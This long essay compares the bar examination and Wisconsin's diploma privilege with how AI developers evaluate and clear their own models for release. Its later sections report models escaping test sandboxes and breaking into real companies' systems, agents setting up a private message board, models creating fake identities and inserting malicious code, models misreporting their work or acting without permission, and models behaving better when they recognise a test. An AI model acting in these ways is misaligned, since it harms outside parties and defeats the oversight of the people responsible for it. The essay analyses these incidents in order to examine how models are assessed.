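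These states all require several years of practice in addition to the Wisconsin diploma, and they require the same of lawyers who passed an examination. More than half the states will therefore license someone who has never taken a bar examination, provided she has a track record. New graduates and newly released AI models lack one. These licensing rules are good evidence that a receiving state does not have to require an examination. They are much weaker evidence that the diploma was an adequate check, since a state might accept these lawyers simply because few of them apply.

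### The challenge to Wisconsin's rule

Graduates who wanted to move into Wisconsin had the opposite complaint. Christopher Wiesmueller, who had studied law at Oklahoma City University, sued members of the state's supreme court and Board of Bar Examiners because graduates of other states' schools had to take a bar examination that Wisconsin graduates could skip. He lost his stake in the case when he passed the examination, and his wife Corrine, a graduate of the same school, replaced him as a plaintiff.

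The case twice reached the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Wisconsin. In January 2008 the court overturned a refusal to let the case proceed as a class action, according to FindLaw's *Wiesmueller v. Kosobucki* (2008). The trial judge later dismissed the claim without hearing evidence, and the plaintiffs appealed again.

The plaintiffs relied on the Constitution's commerce clause, which gives Congress power over trade between the states and which courts also use to strike down state laws that discriminate against it. Posner, writing for the appeals court in July 2009, compared them to apple growers in Washington state who had challenged a North Carolina grading rule that would have forced them to unpack and relabel their fruit. In the Wisconsin case the product was legal services, and graduates of schools outside the state faced extra obstacles before they could sell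 them.

Posner did not treat the privilege as plain discrimination against outsiders, because Wisconsin's law schools admit students from other states and their graduates can use the privilege wherever they come from. But the rule gave people a reason to study in Wisconsin when they might have preferred elsewhere, so the state needed at least a minimal justification for it.

Wisconsin defended the rule mainly by arguing that its law schools taught Wisconsin law. Posner pointed out that the rule did not require this and that the courses it listed were standard. The state's lawyer acknowledged having no personal knowledge that the two schools taught more Wisconsin law than others did. Posner added that the two schools might even have had less reason to teach it, because their students did not have to pass the Wisconsin examination.

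The state might also have argued that its supreme court trusted only the two local schools. Posner thought this "cannot make any sense" if they taught no more Wisconsin law than many schools elsewhere. That seems too quick, because a court can reasonably trust a school it supervises more than one it doesn't, even if both use the same textbooks. Wisconsin did claim a supervisory role for the court, but Posner saw no indication that the court exercised it. The 1971 rules, in which the court dictated a large part of both schools' curriculum, would have been useful evidence of supervision. They would have been less useful for showing that the schools taught Wisconsin law, since the compulsory subjects were general ones such as contracts.

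The appeals court sent the case back because the early dismissal had left what Posner called an "evidentiary vacuum". It took no view on who should win, but warned that winning might not help the plaintiffs, because Wisconsin could end the unequal treatment by making its own graduates take the examination too.

The suit ended before the evidence was produced. In December 2009 the trial judge, Barbara Crabb, withdrew its class status. Zemlicka's *Wisconsin attorney continues diploma privilege challenge* reported that Crabb thought Wiesmueller was not yet ready to conduct a constitutional class action. The following March the state settled for $7,500. The settlement barred the couple from ever challenging the state's admission rules again, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Judge dismisses Wis. bar exam challenge*. Corrine Wiesmueller was due to take the Wisconsin examination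 that July, according to the ABA Journal's *Out-of-State Law Grad Settles Suit Over Wis. 'Diploma Privilege' for $7,500*.

Christopher Wiesmueller told the Wisconsin Law Journal (2010) that the suit seemed likely only to force everyone to take the examination, which was not his aim. He also expected a difficult question about "how much Wisconsin law is enough to justify the privilege". The courts never answered it, so the case did not settle whether a state may trust its own schools' certificates while refusing similar ones from elsewhere. Marquette University Law School's *Court Unanimously Affirms Diploma Privilege* (2010) reported that Wisconsin's supreme court voted 7–0 in October 2010 to keep the privilege unchanged, rejecting a petition from lawyers who wanted it either extended or abolished.

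## Did the bar examination protect clients better than the diploma?

Most of the research on whether diploma privilege harms clients appeared after Wisconsin's supreme court voted to keep it in 2010. Researchers relied heavily on disciplinary records, because states publish those and don't measure how well lawyers serve their clients. The studies suggest that requiring a bar examination prevents at most a small amount of misconduct. There is less evidence on competence, which the examination is meant to test.

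### Discipline in Wisconsin

In a 2022 history of the privilege in the Georgetown Journal of Legal Ethics, Markovic also used Wisconsin to test whether the privilege harms the public. Markovic first compared states using the ABA's annual survey of disciplinary authorities. From 2015 to 2017, Wisconsin's authorities received 7.4 complaints a year for every 100 lawyers, close to the average of 7.3. They charged 0.16% of lawyers with misconduct each year, about half the average, and only five of the 38 jurisdictions with data had a lower rate.

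Comparisons between states are weak evidence, because states differ in how easy it is to complain and how readily officials bring charges. Arizona received four times as many complaints per lawyer as Delaware, but its lawyers were probably not four times as bad. Wisconsin's low charge rate could be due to honest lawyers or to lenient officials. A similar comparison in a JURIST commentary (2020) found no correlation between the strictness of licensing examinations and the rate of ethical violations, but it has the same problem.

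Markovic's second comparison avoids this by staying within Wisconsin, where one authority disciplines all lawyers. It covers 666 public disciplinary decisions from 2005 to 2019. Lawyers with diploma privilege made up 62.9% of the active lawyers based in the state. They accounted for 62.0% of the decisions, or 64.0% when lawyers who now practise elsewhere are excluded. Neither figure differs significantly from 62.9%.

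Markovic's study had too few cases to support its conclusion that the examination has no effect on misconduct. Among lawyers based in Wisconsin, there were about 4.3 disciplinary decisions for every 100 with diploma privilege and 4.1 for every 100 others. If the true rate were about a quarter higher for the diploma group, the study would probably have missed the difference.

The two groups also studied at different schools, and many lawyers in the second group had practised in another state before moving to Wisconsin. Markovic checked small random samples from each group and found them similar in experience and type of practice. But the comparison can't show how Wisconsin's own graduates would have behaved if they had needed to pass an examination.

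### Before and after the rule changed

Rozema came closer to a fair test by following graduates of the same law schools before and after four states gave up diploma privilege in the 1980s. The study tracked public sanctions against those graduates and against lawyers in nearby states whose rules had not changed. If sanctions fell only among the graduates of those schools, the new bar examination requirement was a plausible cause.

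This design also reduces a selection problem that affects most research on the subject. Disciplinary records cover only people who became lawyers, so they can't show how those who failed the examination would have behaved with a licence. Before the four states changed their rules, they licensed weak graduates along with strong ones, so Rozema's data covered both.

According to the study's conclusion, reprinted in TaxProf Blog's *Rozema* (2021), 1.7% of lawyers licensed without the examination received a public sanction within ten years, compared with between 0.8% and 2.0% of those who had passed it. Within 25 years a gap had opened, with 5.1% of the first group and 3.9% of the second sanctioned.

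Even this small difference may not be due to the bar examination. Around the same time, the four states also began requiring the MPRE, the separate ethics test, and one of them tightened its character checks. According to Markovic, Rozema estimated in a larger study that adopting the MPRE cut misconduct by 20%. A fall from 5.1% to 3.9% is about 24%, so the ethics test could explain most of it. That would still support outside testing, but of professional rules rather than general legal knowledge.

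Markovic also doubts that an examination taken at the start of a career would take two decades to make a difference. This is reasonable, but lawyers receive so few sanctions in their first ten years that an early effect would be hard to detect. Rozema had to estimate how many of the schools' graduates became lawyers after the change, and four small states may not be typical of the country.

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. In Rozema's four states, sanctions were about 30% more common without the examination, and Markovic's Wisconsin figures are consistent with a difference nearly that large.

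### Low scores and later discipline

Other researchers have asked whether lawyers who did badly in the examination get into more trouble later. The largest such study, *The High Cost of Lowering the Bar* (Anderson and Muller, 2019), was written when California's law school deans wanted the state to reduce its pass mark from 1440 out of 2000 to between 1330 and 1360. California lowered it to 1390 in 2020.

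Anderson and Muller collected the public records of 240,707 California lawyers but could not get their examination scores. They estimated each score from the typical entrance test results at the lawyer's law school, then modelled how discipline varied with that estimate among about 105,000 of the lawyers. A lawyer who barely passed, with a score of 1440, had an estimated 8.8% chance of discipline over a 35-year career. At a score of 1330, the estimate was 19%. For a typical lawyer who passed at the first attempt, it was 3.7%.

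Giving everyone from a school the same score is crude, so Anderson and Muller also compared lawyers by the month they joined the California bar. Most who join in December passed the exam on their first attempt, while more than half of those who join in June have failed it before. After adjusting for the mix in each group, they estimated the discipline rate after 35 years at about 3.8% for first-time passers and over 12% for repeaters. A study of Tennessee lawyers, summarised by Markovic, found that those who passed on their second attempt were twice as likely to face discipline as those who passed on their first.

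There is good evidence that lawyers with low scores are disciplined more often, but it is less clear that poor legal knowledge is the reason, and Anderson and Muller do not claim that it is. Graduates with weaker records are more likely to work alone or in small firms, often on divorces and criminal cases. Clients in those fields complain more, and a lawyer without office staff is more likely to miss a call or a deadline.

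A Connecticut study by Levin and colleagues used individual records, which the California study lacked. Failing the bar examination predicted later discipline, but the relationship was not statistically significant once the researchers controlled for law school grades and the school's rank. This suggests that the school already had most of the useful information. A law school that certified only students with good grades might screen out many of the same people. In practice, though, diploma privilege is not that selective, since the vast majority of University of Wisconsin law graduates qualify for it.

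The California repeaters all eventually became lawyers, which also shows how few people the examination keeps out. Nearly 90% of 2017 graduates of ABA-accredited schools passed a bar examination within two years, and most states don't limit attempts. The examination delays most weak candidates and makes them study again.

The bar examination does deter some lawyers. Chilton, Goldin, Rozema and Sanga studied states that let experienced lawyers skip it when they move. CLEAR's *Research*, which summarises the study, reports that these waivers increase the number of experienced lawyers getting new licences by 38%. (This CLEAR is an association of licensing regulators, not the chief justices' committee of the same name.) The extra lawyers tend to come from less selective schools and have higher rates of discipline. Retesting therefore seems to keep out some riskier lawyers, though perhaps mainly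 because they would rather not sit the test.

### Misconduct and competence

Disciplinary records are a poor measure of a lawyer's competence. Only 12.9% of the Wisconsin decisions involved a breach of the duty of competence, and in Connecticut the figure was 4%. Common violations in Connecticut included neglecting clients, failing to communicate with them and mishandling their money. The average lawyer in the Wisconsin cases had been practising for more than 23 years, and a test of contract law seems unlikely to prevent a lawyer from stealing from a client decades later.

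Disciplinary records omit many failures. A client who loses a case because her lawyer missed an argument may never find out, and authorities dismiss 87% of complaints before a hearing. Some states also issue private reprimands or send lawyers with addictions to treatment instead of disciplining them. A badly prepared lawyer who is polite and returns calls could keep a clean record for decades.

The most direct evidence on competence comes from Nevada. David Faigman, dean of UC Law San Francisco, had criticised California's high pass mark in a newspaper, and Richard Trachok, who chaired Nevada's Board of Bar Examiners, defended the examination. According to UC Law San Francisco's *Research by UC Law SF's David Faigman and Colleagues Spurs Bar Exam*, the two realised that neither had data and agreed to collect some.

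The researchers invited 1,414 recently admitted Nevada lawyers to take part, and 524 did. Supervisors, colleagues and judges rated them on skills such as analysing problems, finding the relevant facts and writing clearly. Lawyers who scored one standard deviation higher on their first bar examination were rated 2% higher by supervisors and 4% higher by judges, but no higher by colleagues. About half of the 84 participants who had failed at the first attempt were rated at or above the average.

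In a 2023 Nevada Lawyer article with Faigman, Trachok accepted that the profession had "mistakenly placed our reliance on the bar exam" as the only way to establish minimum competence. Heads of licensing boards rarely say this about their main test, and the admission makes the study harder to dismiss as the work of critics.

The study has weaknesses, though. Participants volunteered and chose their own raters, so lawyers with poor reputations may have declined to take part or picked their friends. Nearly all the ratings fell between three and five on a five-point scale, so a difference of 4%, or 0.2 points, is larger than it sounds. Everyone in the sample had eventually passed the exam, and people who never pass might have done worse. The results are fairly good evidence that scores are poor predictors of which licensed lawyers will be effective, but much weaker evidence that a state could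 safely license everyone who fails.

### What the examination tests, and who fails it

The design of the test makes the weak link between scores and performance less surprising. Candidates answer questions from memory under time limits, whereas practising lawyers are expected to look things up. The version used in most states has not tested interviewing or negotiation. The NextGen UBE covers more of these skills, so the Nevada findings may not fully apply to it.

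Law school grades already measure much of what the bar examination measures. In a New York study, the correlation between grades and examination scores was 0.68 after adjustment for each school's selectivity. In 1976 a federal appeals court upheld the use of bar examinations but asked why a state needed one if its main proven link was to grades. Moran, who once graded Wisconsin's examination, thought an essay good enough to pass it would fail in a course at the state university's law school.

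One answer to the court is that a B at one school may represent much less knowledge than a B at another, and that a school can raise its grades whenever it likes. A common examination gives states a check on grades even if it measures the same abilities. The case for an examination is strongest where schools vary widely, and weaker in a state with two schools that the supreme court already supervises.

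The examination also excludes some groups more than others. In 2021 the pass rate for white law graduates was 24 percentage points higher than for Black graduates, 15 points higher than for Native American graduates and 13 points higher than for Hispanic graduates. These gaps make it more important to know whether the test protects clients. They do not prove that the questions are biased, since unequal schooling or money could also produce them.

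Money matters partly because so many people who fail at first pass later. An Iowa bar committee estimated that getting from graduation to admission cost $29,000, presumably including months without a lawyer's salary. In a national study that Markovic cites, about 2% of white candidates failed once and did not try again, compared with 5% of Hispanic and nearly 11% of Black candidates. Some of those who gave up were probably no weaker than others who could afford a second attempt.

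The examination also hurts some clients by limiting the supply of lawyers. Rozema has estimated that abolishing it would increase that supply by 16%, according to ABA Journal's *How could alternative licensure alter lawyer labor supply?*. A slightly higher risk of hiring a bad lawyer might be worth taking for someone who otherwise couldn't afford one.

### The examiners' defence

The National Conference of Bar Examiners (NCBE) set out its case for the bar examination in 2020, when graduates were asking states to waive it because of COVID-19. NCBE argued that diploma privilege gives law schools the courts' job of protecting the public, with "no independent, vetted, objective, or consistent final check" on their graduates. This argument is as much about who should decide whether graduates are fit to practice as about how well the examination predicts their performance.

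Other regulators pointed to how many people fail the examination. The Wyoming State Bar reported pass rates of 50%, 73% and 59% at three successive examinations and warned that replacing the test with a diploma would "abdicate the duty" of courts and examiners. But a high failure rate shows only that the test is hard, and the dispute is over whether the people who fail it are incompetent. Most of those from accredited schools will later pass.

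Critics replied that NCBE sells the exam it was defending. The legal news site Above the Law said it had the "biggest vested interest in maintaining the bar exam". That interest is a fair reason to be cautious about NCBE's advice on whether states need an examination. It gives less reason to distrust the marking, because NCBE gains nothing obvious by passing a weak candidate, whereas a law school gains by graduating one.

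The critics also have interests at stake. Law schools look better when more of their graduates become lawyers, and deans led the campaign for a lower pass mark in California. The best response to both sides is to ask for data, much of which NCBE and the state examiners hold. Anderson and Muller, who worry about lower standards, and Markovic, who wants to revive the privilege, all call for research using the full records.

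### When the outside examiner fails

An examiner can be independent of the law schools and still do its job badly. California adopted an $8.25 million plan to develop its own bar examination instead of using NCBE's questions, and candidates first took a new online version in February 2025. It had such serious problems that 14 law school deans urged the state's supreme court to improve the examination and offer remedies to those affected.

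The dispute continued long after the results came out. Law360's *Deal Reached In California Bar Exam Class Action* reported in August 2026 that applicants had settled with the company that supervised the "botched" examination, a month after the State Bar of California settled its own claims against the company. California's law schools had not caused the failure, but their graduates could not get a licence on the school's judgment instead.

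NCBE had its own failure in July 2026, at the first sitting of the NextGen UBE. The ABA Journal reported that nearly 700 candidates in Yakima, Washington, struggled to open the test, and that the state bar association cancelled it that night. A state task force had recommended waiting until 2027 to adopt the examination so that others could find the problems first, but the state supreme court had not agreed.

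The deans of Washington's three law schools asked the court to grant diploma privilege. The court instead offered a conditional waiver for applicants who qualified, a free examination in September, a free transfer to February 2027, or a refund, according to the state bar association (WSBA, 2026). People who had failed before could not get the waiver. That distinction has some support in the California and Tennessee research, although it was hard on candidates who had prepared for a test they never got to take.

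NCBE (2026) apologised to the applicants, and in December it contributed $50,000 to a fund for their costs (Hill, 2026, *NCBE kicks in $50K to Washington bar examinee reimbursement fund*). In August the ABA's policymaking body had called for more oversight of bar examinations.

Arkansas had a worse problem, because its examination appeared to be working. *Arkansas finds 82 who shouldn't have passed the bar* (Hill, 2026) reported that the state's supreme court found 82 people who should not have passed at six sittings between July 2020 and July 2024, including the chief justice's son and other relatives of members of the court. ABC News' *Arkansas will suspend attorneys whose bar exam scores were manipulated in scandal* (2026) reported that the state would suspend dozens of lawyers.

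Everyone can see when an examination is cancelled, but clients in Arkansas had no way of knowing that some of the lawyers they hired had failed the bar examination. The earliest of the wrong results dated back six years. A public examiner needs someone to check its work, just as a law school does.

### Licensing without the usual examination

The pandemic gave states a chance to test licensing without the examination. In 2020 Utah, Washington, Oregon, Louisiana and the District of Columbia admitted some graduates based on their degrees. More than 1,000 people used this option, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Over 1,000 New Lawyers Get Licenses Without Taking Bar Exam*. In Washington, 571 applicants chose diploma privilege and fewer than 80 sat the examination that July, according to The Daily Herald's *Hundreds become lawyers in Washington without bar exam*.

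Some of the programmes had strict conditions. Utah required a degree from an ABA-accredited school with a bar pass rate of at least 86%, as well as 360 hours of supervised practice by the end of the year, according to the Utah Bar Admissions Working Group's *Final Report*. Oregon used the same pass-rate threshold, and the District of Columbia required three years of supervision. Utah and Oregon still relied indirectly on the bar examination, because they used earlier graduates' results to decide which schools to trust.

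These graduates could make a useful comparison group, but no one appears to have published a study of how they have done as lawyers. The Washington Supreme Court asked a task force to seek the views of lawyers admitted in 2020 and their supervisors, and to look for data on people licensed without an examination. Disciplinary records would not be very useful yet, because Anderson and Muller found almost no public discipline in California lawyers' first ten years. A real difference might not appear until the 2030s or later.

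Since then, several states have looked for other ways to assess new lawyers. The ABA, which had condemned diploma privilege in 1921, endorsed alternatives to the bar examination for the first time in May 2024. New Hampshire was already admitting small numbers of people through an honours programme, and Oregon through a portfolio of supervised work.

Other states are following. Washington's supreme court approved supervised routes in March 2024, including one for students who complete 500 hours of legal work, but none was in effect when the July 2026 examination collapsed, according to Balls & Strikes, a legal commentary site. Deseret News (2025) reported that Utah adopted a permanent "skills-based, practice-ready" route that year. New Mexico approved an alternative in 2026.

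Nevada is changing its bar examination. From February 2027, candidates will take a multiple-choice test of basic law, which they can sit from the middle of law school. Shortly after graduation, they will take a test of practical tasks. They must also complete 60 hours of supervised practice. Trachok said he would not have been willing to give up the national multiple-choice test without the Nevada study.

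Supervised practice should reveal skills that a written test misses, such as dealing with an anxious client. But it relies on supervisors, who may be generous to an employee they like or need. The Wyoming State Bar objected that this merely hands the gatekeeping to someone else. Oregon partly answers that objection by having its examiners grade the work, which costs more than marking multiple-choice answers. There is not yet good evidence on whether clients of lawyers licensed this way do better or worse.

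### How much trust the examination has earned

States have trusted the bar examination more than the evidence justifies. It may prevent some misconduct, but the best estimate is that it keeps about one lawyer in 80 from misconduct over 25 years, and the ethics test may account for much of that benefit. The evidence that the examination identifies competent lawyers is weaker still. Where a court closely supervises the law school, as in Wisconsin, no good evidence shows that also requiring graduates to take the examination would make clients noticeably safer.

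The studies of diploma privilege cover only accredited schools, Wisconsin's two and four state-run schools elsewhere, so they do not support trusting every diploma. Graduates of schools without ABA approval do much worse on the bar examination, and nobody has studied what would happen if a modern state licensed them all. An outside test could matter much more where no one inspects the institution that issues the certificate.

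## How do AI developers clear their own models for release?

AI developers write most of the rules for clearing their own models for release, although some laws now require them to publish those rules. In Wisconsin, by contrast, the state supreme court sets much of the coursework required for diploma privilege.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which build the strongest public models, follow broadly similar release processes. If tests suggest that a model has crossed a capability threshold in the company's safety framework, staff check whether its safeguards are strong enough for that capability. Senior people then decide whether to release it.

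### Where the thresholds come from

Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, a model from September, covers three main risks under that policy: help with chemical and biological weapons, automation of AI research, and misalignment, meaning the model itself acts against what people want. A separate chapter covers hacking ability.

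Anthropic has two thresholds for weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could in effect replace the experts whose scarcity holds back the development of new weapons. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also uses thresholds. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a model is at the Critical level for cybersecurity if, with the right tools and access, it can find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels and sets an alert point below them to give staff some warning before a model reaches them.

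A bar examination's pass mark is a number, such as 260 in Minnesota, whereas AI developers' thresholds describe what a model could do in the world. No single test measures that directly, so staff have to choose tasks that stand in for the dangerous ability and decide how good a result would have to be to meet the threshold. The threshold for AI research comes closest to a number. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 asks whether AI has caused a sustained doubling in the pace of its own development, but staff must still estimate how fast the work would have gone without AI.

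A capability threshold mostly determines which precautions a model needs, and crossing one doesn't usually stop a release. On 1 September OpenAI announced that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity, then released it as GPT-6 Astra with stronger safeguards. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 had CB-1 capabilities and released it with extra protections in biology. Arizona similarly lets bar candidates who narrowly fail practise under an experienced lawyer's supervision, but most states do not.

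### Safeguards and signatures

Anthropic usually releases its most capable model in two forms. Anyone can use the Fable version, which has automated filters that block risky requests in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos is the same model with looser filters, and only organisations and people Anthropic has vetted can access it directly. The company is thus certifying a combination of model, safeguards and users, and the same model might be acceptable in one combination but not another.

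Developers judge safeguards mainly by attacking them. Their staff and outside testers look for "jailbreaks", which are ways of getting a model to answer requests it should refuse. Anthropic found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak in Fable 5.1, and it set the filters wide enough to block some harmless requests. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra for jailbreaks both internally and externally, and concluded that the model was significantly more robust than its predecessors. These results are useful evidence, but a limited number of testers may miss jailbreaks that millions of users could find with months to try.

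Nearly all the people who approve the result work for the company or sit on its board. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision on whether a model had crossed a threshold and whether its safeguards were adequate. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the company's leadership decides, and a safety committee of the board can reverse the decision. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework relies on the company's governance councils.

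Anthropic also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company and choose some of its directors. In April 2026, Anthropic gave the trust the power to request an outside review of its risk reports and to approve the company's choice of reviewers. These powers are a meaningful check on who reviews the reports, but they do not let the trust veto a release.

Both companies now also check models before their own staff use them. OpenAI has an alignment test that can block internal use, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) describes a review before internal deployment. A capable model can do damage from inside the company before it is released, so a check only at release would come too late for some dangers.

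Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.1 runs to more than 200 pages. The company also publishes separate risk reports that cover all its models together, including unreleased ones, with some passages redacted. Anthropic itself ran most of the evaluations in the card. Outside testers contributed to several chapters, and the company considered their findings when it decided to launch.

### Claude Mythos 5.2

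Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026, along with its more restricted counterpart, Fable 5.2. The company decided that the model was below the CB-2 threshold and that the risk from misalignment was low. Its staff had many measurements, but none led directly to either conclusion.

One of the biology exercises gave participants 16 hours to work on a difficult scientific problem with the model's help. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a detailed review by Mowshowitz (2026), quotes the results. The exercise had two scenarios with 16 participants each, and 13 in one and 14 in the other said they could not have finished in time without the model. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 15 working days without the model, compared with an estimate of 8.4 days for work done with Opus 5.5. But no report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overestimated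 how original its ideas were.

The hours and scores are rough measurements because they depend on the opinions of participants and graders. Anthropic's conclusion that the model could not replace a rare expert is a judgement based on those measurements. Mowshowitz agreed with it but wanted to know how much higher the numbers would have had to be to cross the threshold. His complaint is fair, because a company that doesn't say in advance which result would count as failing can always find a reason to treat the latest result as a pass.

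The decision about AI research was closer. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Mythos 5.2 without pay and let Anthropic edit the text of the review before both published it (METR, 2026). METR thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research, but a few days before the release it had also estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Anthropic's threshold was 2, and it treated the model as below that in the system card. Mowshowitz objected strongly to this.

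The day after the release, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its planned stock market listing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. The policy allows either kind of evidence, so the two statements don't strictly contradict each other. Still, a reader who relied on the card alone would have misjudged how close the company was to the threshold.

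Anthropic could measure some behaviour relevant to misalignment. Help Net Security, a trade news site, reported on a test in which the company deliberately weakened a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment meant to contain the model. Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5, a model from earlier in the year. But a model may behave better when it recognises a test, and *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) criticised the card for giving little idea of how much this changed the results.

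Anthropic gets from such tests to a rating of "low" through an argument that it set out in the August risk report and updates for each new model. It argues that its models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities, and that a severe, general misalignment that nobody has noticed is very unlikely, partly because earlier Claude models did not turn out to have one. It also argues that safeguards would probably limit the harm if the model did misbehave. The report lists ways this argument could fail, such as the model having stronger hidden abilities than the company believes. It also includes a review of the risk assessment by Claude itself, which is unusual but hardly independent.

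Developers sometimes set aside a test score on their own judgement. When Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 on running covert influence campaigns, a version trained without the usual refusals scored within the range for one of the company's thresholds on harmful manipulation. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because the test seemed too easy to separate strong models and used simulated people as targets. Both reasons are sensible. A bar examiner might also throw out a question she thought was badly written, but she would do so for every candidate and would have nothing to gain from the result.

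Overall, Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's risk ratings remain "a function of vibes" and that most of the time the decisions are good. The evidence from Mythos 5.2 fits that description fairly well. Anthropic gathers a great deal of data and discloses much that is unflattering, but a more cautious outsider with the same data could have reached a different verdict on AI research.

### The model OpenAI shelved

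The best evidence that a developer will fail its own model comes from OpenAI. In September 2026 the company was preparing to launch GPT-6.1 Astra within weeks in ChatGPT and Codex, its coding tool. The model was better than its predecessors at writing and finishing hard tasks without human help. On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had scrapped the release, and the company confirmed it the same day.

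Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained the decision to the newspaper. She said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", as Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. According to Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, the model had got worse in two areas: it was not always honest with users about what it had done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

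OpenAI gave up a finished product it could have sold, and no regulator appears to have forced it to. Moran, who taught at Wisconsin's law school, became more willing to fail students there because no later examination would screen them out. Something similar may have happened at OpenAI, where the safety team knew that if it missed a problem, users would be the next to find it.

The case may be weak evidence of what OpenAI would do in a calmer year. Zeff calls it a rare example of a major developer dropping a release over safety, and it followed a summer of embarrassing incidents. OpenAI also lost less by dropping the release because it could move quickly to a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, which it released in November.

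It is also hard to tell how strict OpenAI was being. Earlier the same month, Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 and reported that it was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models, and more willing to make knowingly false statements when it expected them to do little harm. Its overall misaligned behaviour was slightly worse than that of Opus 5 but better than that of Mythos 5. OpenAI's model may have had much more serious faults, or OpenAI may have had a higher standard. Each company used its own tests, so outsiders cannot compare the two decisions the way Illinois can compare candidates from Minnesota and Wisconsin.

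### Break-ins during testing

The incidents of that summer are the strongest evidence against relying on developers' own assessments. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during an internal test. *OpenAI says AI model hacked another company's systems during internal test* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reports that the model exploited a software flaw and acted autonomously, and that OpenAI called the break-in an "unprecedented cyber incident". Researchers discovered only later that OpenAI's agents, models that work through tasks on their own, had also set up a message board for themselves.

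Nine days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic said that three of its Claude models had reached the open internet during cybersecurity tests and gained access to the systems of three real organisations (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Anthropic says AI models accessed systems of 3 real organizations during testing*). Meta described similar behaviour in its own testing. Google, one of the last large developers to report a lapse, disclosed in September that its Gemini model had broken into three companies (Sabin, 2026, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*). Moon (2026), in *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*, attributes the break-ins to a testing partner's mistake in setting up the environment.

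A model in a hacking test is supposed to break into something, so these incidents were partly failures to keep it away from real targets. But some behaviour is harder to blame on poor containment. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that the UK government's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during cyber tests, including attempts to create fake online identities and to insert malicious code into an open-source project. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for most of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for two.

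The public learned about the break-ins at the four companies largely because the companies disclosed them. They deserve some credit, though the timing suggests that OpenAI's announcement pressured the others to search their own records or publish what they already knew. If a developer had kept quiet about an intrusion that the victim had not detected, outsiders might never have found out.

Testing an AI model can harm others, unlike giving a law graduate the bar examination. It also happens before the developer has decided whether the model is safe, so a rule that applied only at release would not have protected Hugging Face.

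The incidents changed how the developers assess risk. When Anthropic released Mythos 5, it rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "very low". In August it raised the rating to "low", citing greater uncertainty after the disclosures. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks to strengthen its controls and held back certain larger training runs until 28 August. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI concluded isolated computing environments alone could not contain its most capable models. OpenAI now monitors all internal uses in which a model has access to tools.

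These responses were reasonable, but they also mean that the earlier assessments were too confident. Anthropic's "very low" rating lasted about two months. In September, the company reported that an outside testing partner had seen Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in a sandbox to read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident low severity.

### Changing the rules

An AI developer can rewrite its safety framework whenever it chooses, as Anthropic has done repeatedly, whereas law schools with diploma privilege could not rewrite the state's admission rules.

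The largest change came on 24 February 2026, with version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy. The original policy, from 2023, defined levels of capability and the protections each would require. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the company committed to pause if it couldn't put the protections in place in time. As late as 2025, Anthropic described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards. In version 3.0, Anthropic no longer made that promise on the same terms. It separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do, and put less weight on pass-or-fail thresholds and more on an overall assessment of risk.

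Anthropic's explanation was partly that the thresholds had turned out to be "far more ambiguous" than it expected, according to *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap*. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, replied that the company had broken promises that many people relied on when making important decisions. Both points can be right. The CB-2 decision for Mythos 5.2 shows how hard it is to tell when a model has crossed such a threshold. But a promise to pause was valuable because outsiders could hold the company to it, which is much harder to do with a promise to weigh everything up.

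Anthropic has continued to make smaller revisions, reaching version 3.4 of the policy by July 2026. The August risk report lists new versions of the thresholds for AI research and for novel weapons. These changes may well be improvements. Wisconsin's supreme court has also revised its list of compulsory subjects over the years, but the law schools had to argue their case to the court, whereas Anthropic can approve changes to its policy itself.

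Even published ratings can change. The summary of the Mythos 5 system card first rated the misalignment risk "low", and on 25 June Anthropic (2026) corrected it to "very low" to match the rest of the document. By the end of August, "low" was the correct rating. The error did no harm, but it would be difficult to make if each grade stood for a range of probabilities.

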